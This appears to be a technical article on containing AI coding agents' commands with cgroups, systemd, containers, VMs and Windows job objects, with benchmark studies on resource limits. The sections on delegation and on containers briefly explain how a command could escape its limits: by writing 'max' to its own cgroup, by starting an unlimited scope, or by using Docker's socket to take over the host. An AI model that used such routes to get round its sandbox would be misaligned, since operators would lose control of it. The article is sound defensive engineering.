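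`--expand-environment=no` stops `systemd-run` from replacing expressions such as `${HOME}` in the command before it starts the program, which it does by default. Otherwise, if a model wrote a shell loop with a variable `${f}`, `systemd-run` would replace `${f}` with nothing before the shell could use it.

A scope does not accept a limit on open files. systemd's *What Settings Are Currently Available For Transient Units?* lists `LimitNOFILE` among the execution settings, while the settings specific to scopes cover only run time, stop timeout, user, group and OOM policy. Poettering explains in *systemd-run fails with certain properties* (2015) that execution settings don't apply to scopes because the client tool forks the program itself and only asks systemd to manage the resulting process.

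The launching program therefore has to set the limit, as `prlimit` does in the last line. It gives pytest a soft limit of 1,024 descriptors and a hard limit of 4,096, and the workers inherit both. Other per-process limits, such as `RLIMIT_CPU`, must be set the same way. If the command ran as a service instead, `-p LimitNOFILE=1024:4096` would set the same descriptor limits.

### An editor killed along with its linter

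*Linux OOM kills Cursor*, a report on Cursor's forum, illustrates the risk of an editor sharing a scope with the programs it starts. The user's Ubuntu 26.04 machine had 31 GiB of memory and 32 GiB of swap, and the project contained about 549 shell scripts, many of them large. While the agent worked on the project, an editor extension ran the linter ShellCheck on the scripts, and individual linter processes grew to between 11 and 27 GiB.

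The user lists four failures on one day:

| Time | Largest linter reported | Peak memory of the scope | Peak swap of the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:51 | About 24 GiB | 28.3 GB | 28.1 GB |
| 11:10 | About 11 GiB | 28.4 GB | 28.7 GB |
| 11:29 | About 21 GiB | 28.8 GB | 29.2 GB |
| 12:04 | About 26.1 GiB | 27.9 GB | 28.6 GB |

In the last failure, five linters were running at once. The kernel correctly killed a linter, and the editor died only because systemd then ended the rest of the scope, killing Cursor's main process by 12:06. The scope had filled nearly all of the machine's memory and swap, so the shortage was probably machine-wide and not due to a limit on the scope.

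The desktop notification identified Chromium as the cause because the scope's name contained `org.chromium.Chromium`. The user tried to uninstall Chromium and found that it wasn't installed. Cursor is built on Electron, a framework that contains Chromium's code. Cursor replied that the name was a cosmetic fault.

According to that reply, the memory use came from ShellCheck. Since version 0.9, the linter has run an extended analysis that can use tens of gigabytes of memory on large scripts. Turning it off reportedly cuts peak memory from about 30 GB to about 4 GB. Five linters peaking at 4 GB each would still need about 20 GB, so the machine would keep running but have little memory left for anything else.

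Cursor also agreed that a runaway linter should not be able to take down the whole editor. It called child-process isolation on Linux a "known gap" that it was tracking, but gave no date for a fix.

The extension started the linter when a script changed, probably without any request from the agent. A person editing the same files by hand could have triggered it too. Limits on the agent's shell commands alone would not have applied to it, so the limits also have to cover linters, tool servers and anything else that runs in response to the agent's work.

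### What one kill does to the rest of the group

`OOMPolicy` has three possible values, and scopes have supported it since systemd version 253.

| Value | What happens after the OOM killer kills one process in the scope |
|---|---|
| `continue` | systemd logs the kill, and the other processes keep running |
| `stop` | systemd logs the kill and shuts down the rest of the scope |
| `kill` | The kernel kills the whole scope at once, through `memory.oom.group` |

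`DefaultOOMPolicy` sets the default, which is `stop` in systemd's standard configuration. The times in the Cursor report fit this default. When systemd stops a scope, it signals the processes to exit and normally waits 90 seconds before it sends SIGKILL.

With `continue`, the editor would have stayed open, but the extension would have started the linter again after the next edit, and the machine could have run out of memory again. A test runner that replaces killed workers has the same problem. `stop` and `kill` prevent these restarts but also end a harness in the same scope, so none of the three values suits a scope that contains both a harness and a program that restarts killed processes.

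On some machines, a service called systemd-oomd tries to act before the kernel does when memory is short, by killing a whole control group. A harness in the same group as its commands would be killed with them, whatever the policy.

The harness should therefore run outside the group that contains its commands. That group also needs a memory limit low enough to take effect before the machine runs out. On the Cursor user's machine, a limit of 30 GiB for the linters would have been nearly useless, because the desktop and the editor needed memory too. The machine would have run out of memory before the linters reached their limit, and the kernel could then have killed any process.

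### A layout for a 32 GiB laptop

The following layout is illustrative, and its numbers are not measurements. It assumes about 31 GiB is usable, as on the Cursor user's machine.

| Group | Contents | Memory | Swap | Tasks | OOM policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `agent-harness.scope` | The harness | 3 GiB | 0 | 200 | `continue` |
| `agent-tools.scope` | Tool servers and linters | 6 GiB | 0 | 500 | `continue` |
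| `agent-jobs.slice` | All commands of all sessions | 12 GiB | 2 GiB | 1,000 | Set in each scope |
| One scope per command, inside `agent-jobs.slice` | For example, one test run | 8 GiB | 1 GiB | 300 | `kill` |

The first three groups can use 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 GiB of memory, which leaves 10 GiB for the browser, the editor and the kernel. The per-command limits don't add to the total because the slice covers all the commands together.

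Suppose two test runs each grow to 7 GiB. Neither has reached its own limit, but together they exceed the slice's 12 GiB limit. The OOM killer picks a process in one of the runs, and the `kill` policy ends that whole run. The other run continues, and the harness can report the failure to the model.

The five ShellCheck processes would have reached the 6 GiB limit early. The kernel would have killed one ShellCheck process after another, and some scripts would have gone unchecked, but the editor would have stayed open. Even with extended analysis off, a single ShellCheck process can need 4 GB, so this group would have room for only one at its peak.

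The slice's limits go into a file, `~/.config/systemd/user/agent-jobs.slice`:

```
[Slice]
MemoryMax=12G
MemorySwapMax=2G
TasksMax=1000
```

A dash in a slice's name indicates nesting, so systemd puts `agent-jobs.slice` inside `agent.slice`. A processor weight on `agent-jobs.slice` would only affect its share relative to other groups inside `agent.slice`. To favour the desktop's programs, the user has to put `CPUWeight=20` on `agent.slice`, because it sits beside the slice that contains them. The harness and tools should then use `--slice=agent.slice`.

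### Delegation to ordinary users

A user can create these groups without administrator rights because systemd *delegates* a branch of the hierarchy to the user's copy of systemd. The delegation may not include every controller, and the defaults differ between distributions. ArchWiki's *cgroups* says that users can control memory and tasks, while limits on processor time and disk traffic need further delegation. An administrator grants this by adding `Delegate=cpu cpuset io` to the settings of `user@1000.service`, where 1000 is the user's ID.

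A harness may want to create a group for every tool call itself, as AgentCgroup does, rather than through systemd. It then has to follow the single-writer rule in systemd's *CGROUP DELEGATION*, which allows only one program to manage each group. If a harness makes directories in a group that systemd manages, systemd may overwrite its settings. systemd's *The New Control Group Interfaces* requires `Delegate=yes` on any unit whose subgroups another program manages. For a scope with this setting, `OOMPolicy` defaults to `continue`, which suits a harness that handles kills itself.

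Delegation also weakens the limits, because the user owns the files in the delegated branch. A command running under the same account can write "max" into its own group's `memory.max`, or use the user's systemd to start a new scope with no limits. A badly written test suite is unlikely to do either, but a hostile program can.

Limits on the user's whole slice are safer, because only an administrator can change them. For user 1000, the administrator sets them in a file under `/etc/systemd/system/user-1000.slice.d/`. If the agent has a separate account, these limits apply to its processes but not to the developer's programs, and they still cover any new scope created through the agent's own systemd. If the agent shares the developer's account, an alternative is to block the command's access to systemd and to `/sys/fs/cgroup`.

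### Limits that exist only on paper

Red Hat's *MemoryMax not respected in transient .scope with --user option on RHEL8* describes a memory limit that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 accepted but did not enforce. A user started a Python program in a scope with throttling at 0.5 GiB, a maximum of 1 GiB and no swap. `systemctl --user show` reported all three values correctly, but the program exceeded 1 GiB and the OOM killer did not kill it. Red Hat calls this a known bug in systemd on that release.

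The likely cause is that release's default use of version 1 of control groups. According to Debian's manual, version 1 cannot safely delegate controllers to unprivileged processes, so resource control is disabled for users' copies of systemd. Red Hat's public description does not mention this. Knittel reported a possibly related fault in the same release in *Delegation to unprivileged users doesn't work for scopes in systemd*, and Tardon (2022) records a fix for that fault in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.

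A harness can also silently turn off its own limits. The file *solti_exec/utils/cgroups.rs* on docs.rs is part of a small Rust library that starts programs in control groups. By default, if a new process cannot join its group, the library logs the failure and runs the program without limits. On macOS and Windows it logs a warning and ignores the limits. A strict mode is supposed to stop the program from starting, but if the path to the group is longer than 256 bytes, the library skips the group even in strict mode. It also creates its groups at the top of the hierarchy, which systemd reserves for itself.

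To check whether a limit is in force, an operator should start with the running command and not with the harness's configuration:

1. Read `/proc/PID/cgroup`, with the command's process ID in place of `PID`. Under version 2, the answer is one line that starts with `0::` and gives the path of the group. Several numbered lines mean that version 1 is also in use.
2. Under `/sys/fs/cgroup`, go to that path and read `memory.max`, `memory.swap.max`, `pids.max` and `cpu.max`. If a file is missing, the controller is off.
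3. Repeat this for each group above it, because the strictest limit applies. systemd's property `EffectiveMemoryMax` does this comparison for memory, and also takes the machine's physical memory into account.
4. Exceed the limit on purpose with a harmless program.

This command does the last step for memory:

```
systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=200M -p MemorySwapMax=0 \
  python3 -c 'x = b"x" * 500_000_000'
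```

Python tries to fill 500 MB, so the kernel should kill it. If Python exits normally, the limit isn't working. On the Red Hat machine, this test would have revealed the fault that `systemctl` didn't show. An operator should repeat the test after upgrading the system or moving to another machine.

### Containers and virtual machines

A company that hosts agents can give each session its own container. Stopping the container ends every process in it, so the 1,706 processes that accumulated in the Antigravity report would have disappeared with their sessions. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* contains an example of a hardened Docker container with these resource limits:

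`--memory 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100`

The guide gives the values as an example for a container that has no external network and mounts the project's code read-only, so an agent there can analyse code but not edit it in place. The test run in the first section would already need more than 100 tasks.

The container has a 2 GiB memory limit, but without `--memory-swap` it can use another 2 GiB of swap if the host has it. Its two writable tmpfs directories, limited to 100 MB and 500 MB, can take up to 600 MB of the 2 GiB. These size limits also cap how much the agent can write, because most of the container's file system is read-only. Under them, the AI Scientist's attempts to save checkpoints would have failed with "No space left on device" long before the files reached a terabyte.

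In all of Anthropic's configurations, the harness runs inside the boundary together with its commands. This is good for security, because hostile text can influence the harness too. But it also means that a runaway command can stop the harness. An operator can instead run the harness on the host and have it start each command in the container with `docker exec`. The commands must then have no access to Docker's control socket, because a program that can use it can usually take over the host.

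A virtual machine has its own file table and supply of process IDs, while a container shares the host's. Anthropic reports that Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory to each. The larger drawback is usually that a virtual machine does not automatically return memory it has stopped using to the host, whereas containers on one host can share whatever is free.

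gVisor, a program from Google, is a compromise. It handles most of a container's system calls itself, so they don't reach the host's kernel. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about normal speed, but programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Builds and tests often do that, so operators should measure them before choosing gVisor for a coding agent.

Anthropic's lighter option, the sandbox runtime, restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach. It uses bubblewrap on Linux and `sandbox-exec` on macOS. The guide lists no memory, task or processor limits for it, so a sandboxed command may still be able to exhaust the machine. On Linux, a harness can start the sandbox inside a scope to limit the command's resources as well.

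### Windows job objects

Windows has a close equivalent to control groups, called *job objects*.

| What to limit | Linux control group | Windows job object | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the whole tree | Physical memory. The kernel kills a process | Committed memory. The request fails | No limit |
| Size of the tree | Tasks | Processes | Processes of the whole account |
| Processor share | Quota or weight | Quota or weight | Lower priority |
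| Total processor time | No limit | Time in user mode | Each process separately |
| Open files of the whole tree | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Death of the harness | Needs a PID namespace or a service manager | The job can end automatically | launchd can end a process group |

A harness creates a job, sets its limits and assigns a process to it. Children of that process join the job automatically unless the job allows *breakaway*, an option that lets a program start children outside the job. The harness should leave this option off. No process can leave a job once it has joined. The harness should also start the command suspended and assign it to the job before letting it run, so that the command can't start children before the limits apply.

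The job's memory limit covers *committed* memory, which Windows has promised to back with physical memory or its page file. A program that commits 4 GiB uses 4 GiB of the limit, even if it writes to only 1 GiB. Address space that a program has only reserved does not count, so the limit suits large programming-language runtimes better than `RLIMIT_AS` does. When a job reaches the limit, the next request for memory fails and the program usually reports the error itself. Windows has no OOM killer, so the model is more likely to receive a useful message than just "Killed".

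The process limit doesn't count threads, so a limit of 50 would stop a fork bomb but not a single process that starts thousands of threads. Processor limits are fractions of the whole machine, so two processors' worth on an eight-processor machine is 25%. A job can also have a limit on the total processor time that its processes spend running their own code. This would eventually end a command that an agent keeps repeating, if all the repeats ran in the same job.

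The most useful setting for abandoned processes is `JOB_OBJECT_LIMIT_KILL_ON_JOB_CLOSE`, which makes Windows end every process in the job when the last handle to the job closes. If the harness crashes, Windows closes its handles, and the whole tree ends without any clean-up code. The harness must not pass the handle to its child processes, because a copy in a surviving child would keep the job open.

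Since Windows 8, jobs can be nested, so a harness can put each command in its own job inside a larger job for the session. As with cron on Linux, a program that Task Scheduler or another service starts for the agent runs outside these jobs. Agents that work in the Windows Subsystem for Linux usually run in a virtual machine. The user can limit that machine's memory and processors in the `.wslconfig` file, and Linux control groups are also available inside the machine.

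### macOS without a group limit

On a Mac, the harness can set per-process limits and an account-wide process limit. `RLIMIT_CPU` and `RLIMIT_FSIZE` are useful for the same failures as on Linux, but an address-space limit is not useful because ordinary programs on Apple's own processors can show hundreds of gigabytes of address space.

launchd, the service manager on macOS, can start a harness with such limits. When the main process of a launchd job dies, launchd normally kills the remaining members of its process group. That could have ended many of the orphaned tool servers in the Mac reports, except those that had moved to another group. The command `taskpolicy -b` runs a program at background priority, which keeps the desktop responsive while a build runs but puts no ceiling on the build's memory.

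A harness can also add up the memory of its process tree every few seconds and kill the tree if the total exceeds a threshold. This would catch a slow leak but could miss orphaned processes and sudden bursts.

A Mac user needs a virtual machine to set a firm limit on an agent's resources. Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside one. Developers of Mac and iPhone software need a macOS virtual machine instead, because Apple's build tools do not run on Linux. Apple's licence allows two macOS virtual machines at a time on each Mac, which is enough for one developer's agent but severely restricts a company that hosts many agents.

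## How high to set a limit, and what should happen when it is reached

The numbers in the laptop layout above were only examples. To choose better ones, an operator needs to know how much memory agents' commands use and what happens to the agent's work when a limit interrupts a command.

### What coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues measured Claude Code's memory and processor use once a second as it worked on problems from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. Each run had its own container, without resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. Claude Code used GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local graphics card, for 111 problems and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 of the same problems, making 144 runs in total.

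Claude Code itself used about 185 MB of memory. Most of the remaining memory use came from the commands it ran, in bursts of one to two seconds. File searches and Git commands usually added less than 15 MB. In 95% of cases, installing packages added no more than about 233 MB and running tests with Haiku no more than 518 MB. The heaviest commands used far more, and memory use could change by 2.9 GB from one reading to the next.

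In the most extreme run, on the medical-imaging library pydicom, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. No fixed limit suits such a run, because a limit set at the peak would leave about 93% of the allowance unused on average, and a limit set at the average would kill the tests.

Peak memory use in that run was 15.4 times the average. Zheng and colleagues compare this with typical ratios of 2 to 3 for the small web services that many companies run. The comparison overstates the difference because 15.4 is the highest ratio they found. In the run with the lowest peak, memory use reached 197 MB, barely above what Claude Code needs by itself.

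It is hard to predict which runs will use a lot of memory. Zheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of text the model wrote and peak memory. They also ran one problem three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions, but this is weak evidence about memory limits because it covers a single problem and measures time.

Memory use can also grow during a run. Nearly all the runs included at least three consecutive shell calls with the same test command, and in the worst case such repeats left 502 MB in use. A limit high enough for the first call might therefore stop a later one. The paper does not identify what held this memory, but leftover processes are one possibility.

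Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data come from one harness and one benchmark. Agents that compile large programs or analyse scientific data may need much more.

### Limits that add up to more than the machine has

A memory limit is a ceiling, so whatever an agent doesn't use remains available to other programs. The unused 93% is wasted only if the operator reserves it, as a hosting company might when it guarantees each customer a fixed amount. The alternative is *overcommitment*, setting limits that add up to more memory than the machine has and relying on the agents not to need their full allowances at the same time.

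Suppose every agent on a 128 GB machine behaved like the pydicom run, using 230 MB most of the time and 4,060 MB for 2% of the time. If the operator reserves 4,060 MB for each agent, the machine has room for 31. With overcommitment it could run 100, which would need 23 GB between bursts. The remaining 105 GB would cover 27 bursts at once. On average two agents would be bursting at any moment, so if the bursts came independently, the machine would practically never run out of memory.

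Bursts are not always independent. If a company starts a hundred agents on similar jobs in the same minute, many may run their tests at about the same time.

Hosting companies have good reason to accept some of this risk. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TideSand* that processors and memory made up 16% of the total cost of running an agent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and 74% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. They describe several systems that overcommit. DSec, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, admits a new agent whenever the machine's measured use leaves room. The hosting company E2B assigns physical memory only when a program touches it. Its competitor Modal guarantees each customer some processor time and allows more when there is spare capacity.

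Li and colleagues also show the drawbacks of both approaches on a machine with 64 cores, 56 of which the agents could use. With the full allowance reserved for every agent, average processor use was 23% over six hours. An overcommitting policy admitted all the work within the first hour, and the machine then ran at 100% for another hour, which slowed commands.

### Avoided crashes and newly possible solutions

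Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on how resource limits affect an agent's success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task.

Anthropic began the experiment after finding that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of its runs were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Its Kubernetes cluster guaranteed each container the recommended amount of resources and killed any container that exceeded it, so a brief spike could end a run. The leaderboard's container provider allowed containers to exceed the limit temporarily.

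Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same model and harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

| Resources allowed | Runs with infrastructure errors | Change in score from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Roughly 2 points, within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | Almost 4 points |

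The total difference of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The two steps seem to have different causes. Tripling the resources prevented crashes in 3.7% of runs, but the score hardly rose, because in most of those runs the agent had run out of memory while following an approach that would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit prevented crashes in another 1.6% of runs, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, more than half of the gain would have come from runs that did not crash with the limit in place. According to Anthropic, the extra resources let the agent take approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

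On one statistics problem, for example, some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models succeed by writing the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. A tight limit can therefore make an agent fail at a problem it could have solved in another way.

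The recommendations cover both memory and processor capacity, and Anthropic does not report the effect of each separately. In a second experiment, Anthropic varied only memory. It used 227 problems from SWE-bench, another benchmark of software bugs, with ten attempts at each. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic expected a smaller effect than in the first experiment because the SWE-bench problems need fewer resources.

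### How much of the difference could be chance

An agent's score also changes between runs under identical limits. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified benchmark, using three models and two harnesses. The score for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when the model's sampling temperature was zero.

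Anthropic's 6-point spread is as large as the widest of these gaps, but it is a difference between set-ups, and Anthropic found that chance was unlikely to explain it. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest runs of a single set-up.

The 1.54-point gain on SWE-bench is less certain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.67 points. With 227 problems instead of 500, that standard deviation rises to about 1 point. The measured gain is only about one and a half times as large, and Anthropic gives no significance test. The score rose with each increase in memory, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

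An operator who tries two limits once each could easily be misled, because the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 points even if the limits made no difference. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing several independent runs and calculating beforehand how many are needed. They also found that runs of the same problem often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies. One measured run is therefore a poor guide to which commands the next one will use.

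### Choosing a number from measurements

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources for each benchmark problem and a higher limit at which the container is killed. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes, but not so wide that it changes the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Other work may need a different multiple.

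Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method. Its developers ran the problems with generous resources, then chose memory, processor and time settings that did not affect the results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration. Every problem now has an eight-hour time limit. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, although Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so settings that suit one model can still constrain another.

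The developers also treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, which requires fresh runs. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable, even if the problems are the same.

An operator can calibrate limits for ordinary work in a similar way:

1. Run typical jobs several times with generous limits, each command in its own control group.
2. Read `memory.peak`, which records the most memory a group has used, before removing the group.
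3. Set `memory.max` well above the highest normal value, and set a limit on all the commands together that the machine can afford.

If the heaviest ordinary build peaks at 2 GB, for example, a 6 GB limit leaves room for a larger one. That limit would also have stopped any of the linters in the Cursor report long before the linter reached 11 GB. Benchmark limits should rarely affect a result, while limits that defend against denial of service must be low enough to keep the machine working. A single memory limit can often do both, because runaway programs tend to use many times the normal amount. The two aims can conflict when setting a time limit, because a difficult benchmark problem may need eight hours and a fork bomb can disable a machine in seconds.

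### What can happen at the limit

The harm from a badly chosen limit depends partly on what happens when a command reaches it. There are five possible responses, which an operator can combine.

| Response | Memory the command already holds | What the agent experiences | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the command | Becomes free | "Killed", or output that ends abruptly | The command's work is lost |
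| Throttle it | Mostly stays in use | A slow command | It may time out, and its timings are misleading |
| Freeze it | Stays in use unless the kernel swaps it out | A command that pauses | It may time out or lose network connections |
| Delay the next tool call | The command has not started | A slow reply from the model | It does nothing about commands already running |
| Tell the agent | Depends on what the agent does | An explanation | The model may ignore it |

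### Killing

Killing the process is the only one of these responses that reliably frees memory, but Zheng and colleagues argue against it for agents. If the kernel kills the harness, the agent loses the conversation it has built up over several minutes, and a new run may take a completely different route.

Their figures for how long a restart takes are inconsistent. The paper's abstract attributes 56–74% of total run time to starting up and running tools, while its conclusion gives 55–60%. The online summary by Zheng and colleagues supports the abstract's range, with 73.6% for Haiku and 56.5% for GLM, so the conclusion's range may be left over from an earlier version. The summary also attributes 47.7% of Haiku's time to start-up, which would be nearly three minutes of an average 5.8-minute run, but it gives the average container start as 26.5 seconds. Both figures can be correct only if Claude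 Code itself took more than two minutes to start.

The objection is much weaker if the harness has its own group, as in the laptop layout, because a kill then ends one command and leaves the conversation intact. Li and colleagues save and restore whole containers, as described below, which counters Zheng and colleagues' further claim that an agent's context cannot be saved and restored.

Either the kernel's OOM killer or a *user-space OOM daemon*, an ordinary program that runs outside the kernel, can decide which process to kill. The systemd-oomd service from the previous section and Meta's oomd are both user-space daemons. They can apply rules that the kernel's OOM killer doesn't have, such as sparing the harness.

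Zheng and colleagues consider these daemons too slow for agents. They estimate that a daemon needs tens of milliseconds to receive a signal, make a decision and change a setting, and that by then the burst has passed or the kernel has stepped in. But the bursts last one to two seconds, and memory that grows by 3 GB a second grows by only 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, so a daemon that acted at once could manage with a modest reserve.

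The greater obstacle is that these daemons are designed to wait before acting. By default, systemd-oomd acts only after memory pressure has lasted 30 seconds, because killing a group over a brief spike would usually be a mistake. Like the once-a-minute monitor described earlier, it can catch a slow leak but not a two-second burst.

A possible compromise is to let an administrator load a program containing the rules into the kernel. Gushchin's *mm* (short for "memory management") proposes allowing one such program for the whole system and one for each control group. When a group runs out of memory, the kernel would call that group's program, then those of the groups above it, until one freed some memory. If none did, the usual out-of-memory killer would take over.

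### Throttling and freezing in AgentCgroup

AgentCgroup, which Zheng and colleagues built, tries to avoid killing processes. It gives every shell command its own control group inside the agent's group. A small wrapper replaces the shell, so the harness needs no changes. When the harness runs `bash -c` with a command, the wrapper creates a group, moves the command into it, records the command's peak memory and duration, and removes the group when the command exits.

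Separate groups allow `git status` and a test suite to have different limits. They also protect the harness, the program that reads the model's replies, from throttling. If the harness and its commands share a group and their combined memory use passes `memory.high`, the kernel may reclaim the harness's memory as well as the commands', which slows the harness down.

The wrapper covers only commands that start this way, not tool servers or linters. A background server also complicates clean-up, because the kernel does not allow a group to be removed while it still contains a running process. A harness could use a failed removal to detect commands that have left processes running.

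AgentCgroup's second component runs inside the kernel using *eBPF*, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs. The kernel checks these programs for safety, then calls them at fixed points known as hooks. AgentCgroup uses them to give urgent commands priority for processor time and to delay a command when its group passes a memory limit. If memory pressure continues, it freezes the group. Making these decisions in the kernel takes microseconds and doesn't depend on a daemon getting processor time.

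The evaluation replayed recordings of memory use at 50 times the original speed instead of running live agents. Three processes ran at once on a machine with four cores and a patched kernel. One had high priority and peaked at 421 MB, and the other two had low priority and peaked at 406 MB each. Their combined peaks came to about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available.

Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the three processes, a low-priority one. With it, all three finished. AgentCgroup delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, and the high-priority process took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5% of the high-priority process's memory requests took at least 50 milliseconds with AgentCgroup, compared with 71 without it.

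The result shows that slowing some processes can prevent a kill when their memory peaks would otherwise coincide. It doesn't show that the new hooks are necessary, because the comparison was with no isolation. An ordinary `memory.high` on the two low-priority groups, or `memory.low` on the other group, might also have saved the third process. Throttling also wouldn't help if all three processes needed their peak memory for a long time. Each would hold its memory while waiting for the others to release theirs, and the kernel would eventually have to kill a process or move memory to swap.

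### Whether Linux has the hooks

The processor hooks that AgentCgroup uses are part of Linux, but the memory hooks were still only a proposal in May 2026. Corbet (2026), in *Controlling Memory Management with BPF*, reports from a developers' meeting that month that none of the many proposals for controlling memory with eBPF had entered the main kernel.

Zhu posted the seventh version of the memory hooks in *mm* on 26 May 2026 as a request for comments. This version renames the hook that AgentCgroup uses for its delays and lets that hook slow a group that has not reached `memory.high`. Anyone using AgentCgroup at that point would have had to build a patched kernel and adapt the program to the new version.

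A static `memory.low` setting can slow other processes by protecting an idle agent's memory. In Zhu's tests on a machine with 2 GB of memory, one group requested 3 GB and then slept, much as an agent's programs hold memory while the model is writing. A busy neighbouring group completed about 14,800 operations a second when a static setting protected the sleeping group's memory, and about 551,000 when an eBPF program protected that memory only while the first group was active. The load was artificial and the swap space was in the host's memory, so the gain on a real server would probably be smaller.

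Michal Hocko, a kernel developer at SUSE, asked why a program could not change the existing protection settings as needed. Zhu replied that cluster software often manages those settings and would conflict with a second program that changed them. He also wanted brief corrections that leave the administrator's policy in place. Hocko's question is fair for a single machine, where no cluster software interferes and a harness could adjust `memory.low` before and after each command.

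### Telling the agent

Unlike an ordinary program, a model can respond to running out of memory by running fewer tests at once or choosing a package that uses less memory. To do so, it needs to be told that memory ran out, and the message "Killed" doesn't include that information.

AgentCgroup passes information both to and from the agent. Before running a command, the agent can set an environment variable to indicate the resources it expects the command to need, for example `AGENT_RESOURCE_HINT="memory:high"` for a test suite. The wrapper turns the hint into a `memory.high` value for that command's cgroup. If the kernel kills the command or throttles it so severely that it cannot recover, the wrapper adds a sentence to the error output reporting the command's peak memory use and suggesting a smaller attempt.

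Nobody has yet shown how well this works. The replayed recordings involved no model to read the messages, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question to future work. A model may estimate wrongly or request the highest allowance every time. The feedback corrects estimates that are too low but does nothing to lower those that are too high. A hostile prompt could also cause the model to request more. The hints are safe only because the limit on the agent's whole group still applies.

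A harness can tell the agent that it reached a limit without using AgentCgroup or a special kernel. It can read the cgroup's memory counters and add a line such as "The tests reached their 6 GB memory limit. Try fewer workers." It could also state the limit at the start of the session. Doing so might have led more models to choose the version without large packages in the statistics problem from Anthropic's study, though Anthropic did not test this.

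### Delaying the call

TideSand, Li and colleagues' system, makes the agent wait before a command starts instead of slowing commands that are already running. The harness sends its requests to the model through a *proxy*, a program that passes messages on. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the proxy holds back that part of the reply until the machine has enough free capacity. To the harness, the delay is indistinguishable from a slower model. File reads and edits need so little processor capacity that they don't have to wait for it.

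The proxy has to estimate what a command will need before the command runs. TideSand takes the highest processor use among the agent's last three heavy calls. If that figure is at least half of the agent's limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit. It releases the call if the reservation and current use together stay within 70% of the machine's processor capacity, and it applies a similar rule to memory traffic.

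The agents could use 56 cores on the test machine, so the threshold was about 39. Suppose commands already running use 30 cores, and two agents with limits of 8 cores each try to run a benchmark. The first call brings the total to 38 and starts immediately. The second would bring it to 46, so it waits. A smaller call may start before it if there is room, which keeps the machine busy but could leave a large call waiting a long time.

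When memory use passes 90%, TideSand has the kernel swap out most of the memory of agents that are waiting for the model, and it reads the data back before their next command starts. To handle wrong estimates, it also saves a complete copy of some containers before a call that looks heavy. If the machine is overloaded for three seconds, TideSand stops such a call, restores the copy and runs the call again later. This happened to at most 0.44% of calls. Restoring a container doesn't undo what the command did outside it, so a command that had already sent an email or uploaded a file could do it twice.

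Li and colleagues tested TideSand with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and two other benchmarks. They recorded the agents' runs and replayed the same commands under each policy. Their main measure is *tool-call fidelity*, which excludes calls shorter than a second and is the share of the remaining calls that take less than 10% longer than they would with their full resources reserved.

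TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar fidelity. Its fidelity was 7% to 44% higher than that of policies with similar throughput.

Fidelity matters most when an agent measures speed. One of the benchmarks, AlgoTune, asks the agent to make a program faster, so a command slowed by a busy neighbour gives a false result. Li and colleagues scored the same finished solutions under each policy. The average difference from the scores under strict reservation was +77% under overcommitment, with a standard deviation of 278% across 32 problems, so a few extreme results probably account for much of the average. The average difference was −4% under TideSand and +1% between two strict runs.

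This is why they criticise throttling. A throttled command still finishes, but the agent can't tell whether its program is slow or the machine was busy. For a test that only passes or fails, the delay is usually harmless unless it causes a timeout. The fidelity measure also favours TideSand by design, because it leaves out the time a call spends waiting in the queue. A person waiting for the agent to finish is delayed by both queueing and throttling.

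Li and colleagues also compared TideSand with an adaptation of AgentCgroup and found that the adaptation's fidelity was 9% to 42% lower. The adaptation could not create a separate group for each command, so its limits applied to the agent's whole container. It ran as a control loop in an ordinary program, apparently without the kernel hooks. The replayed agents could not respond to its messages, so it raised a command's allowance after 30 seconds of throttling. The comparison is good evidence that throttling whole containers distorts timings, but it does not test the parts of AgentCgroup that Zheng and colleagues consider most important.

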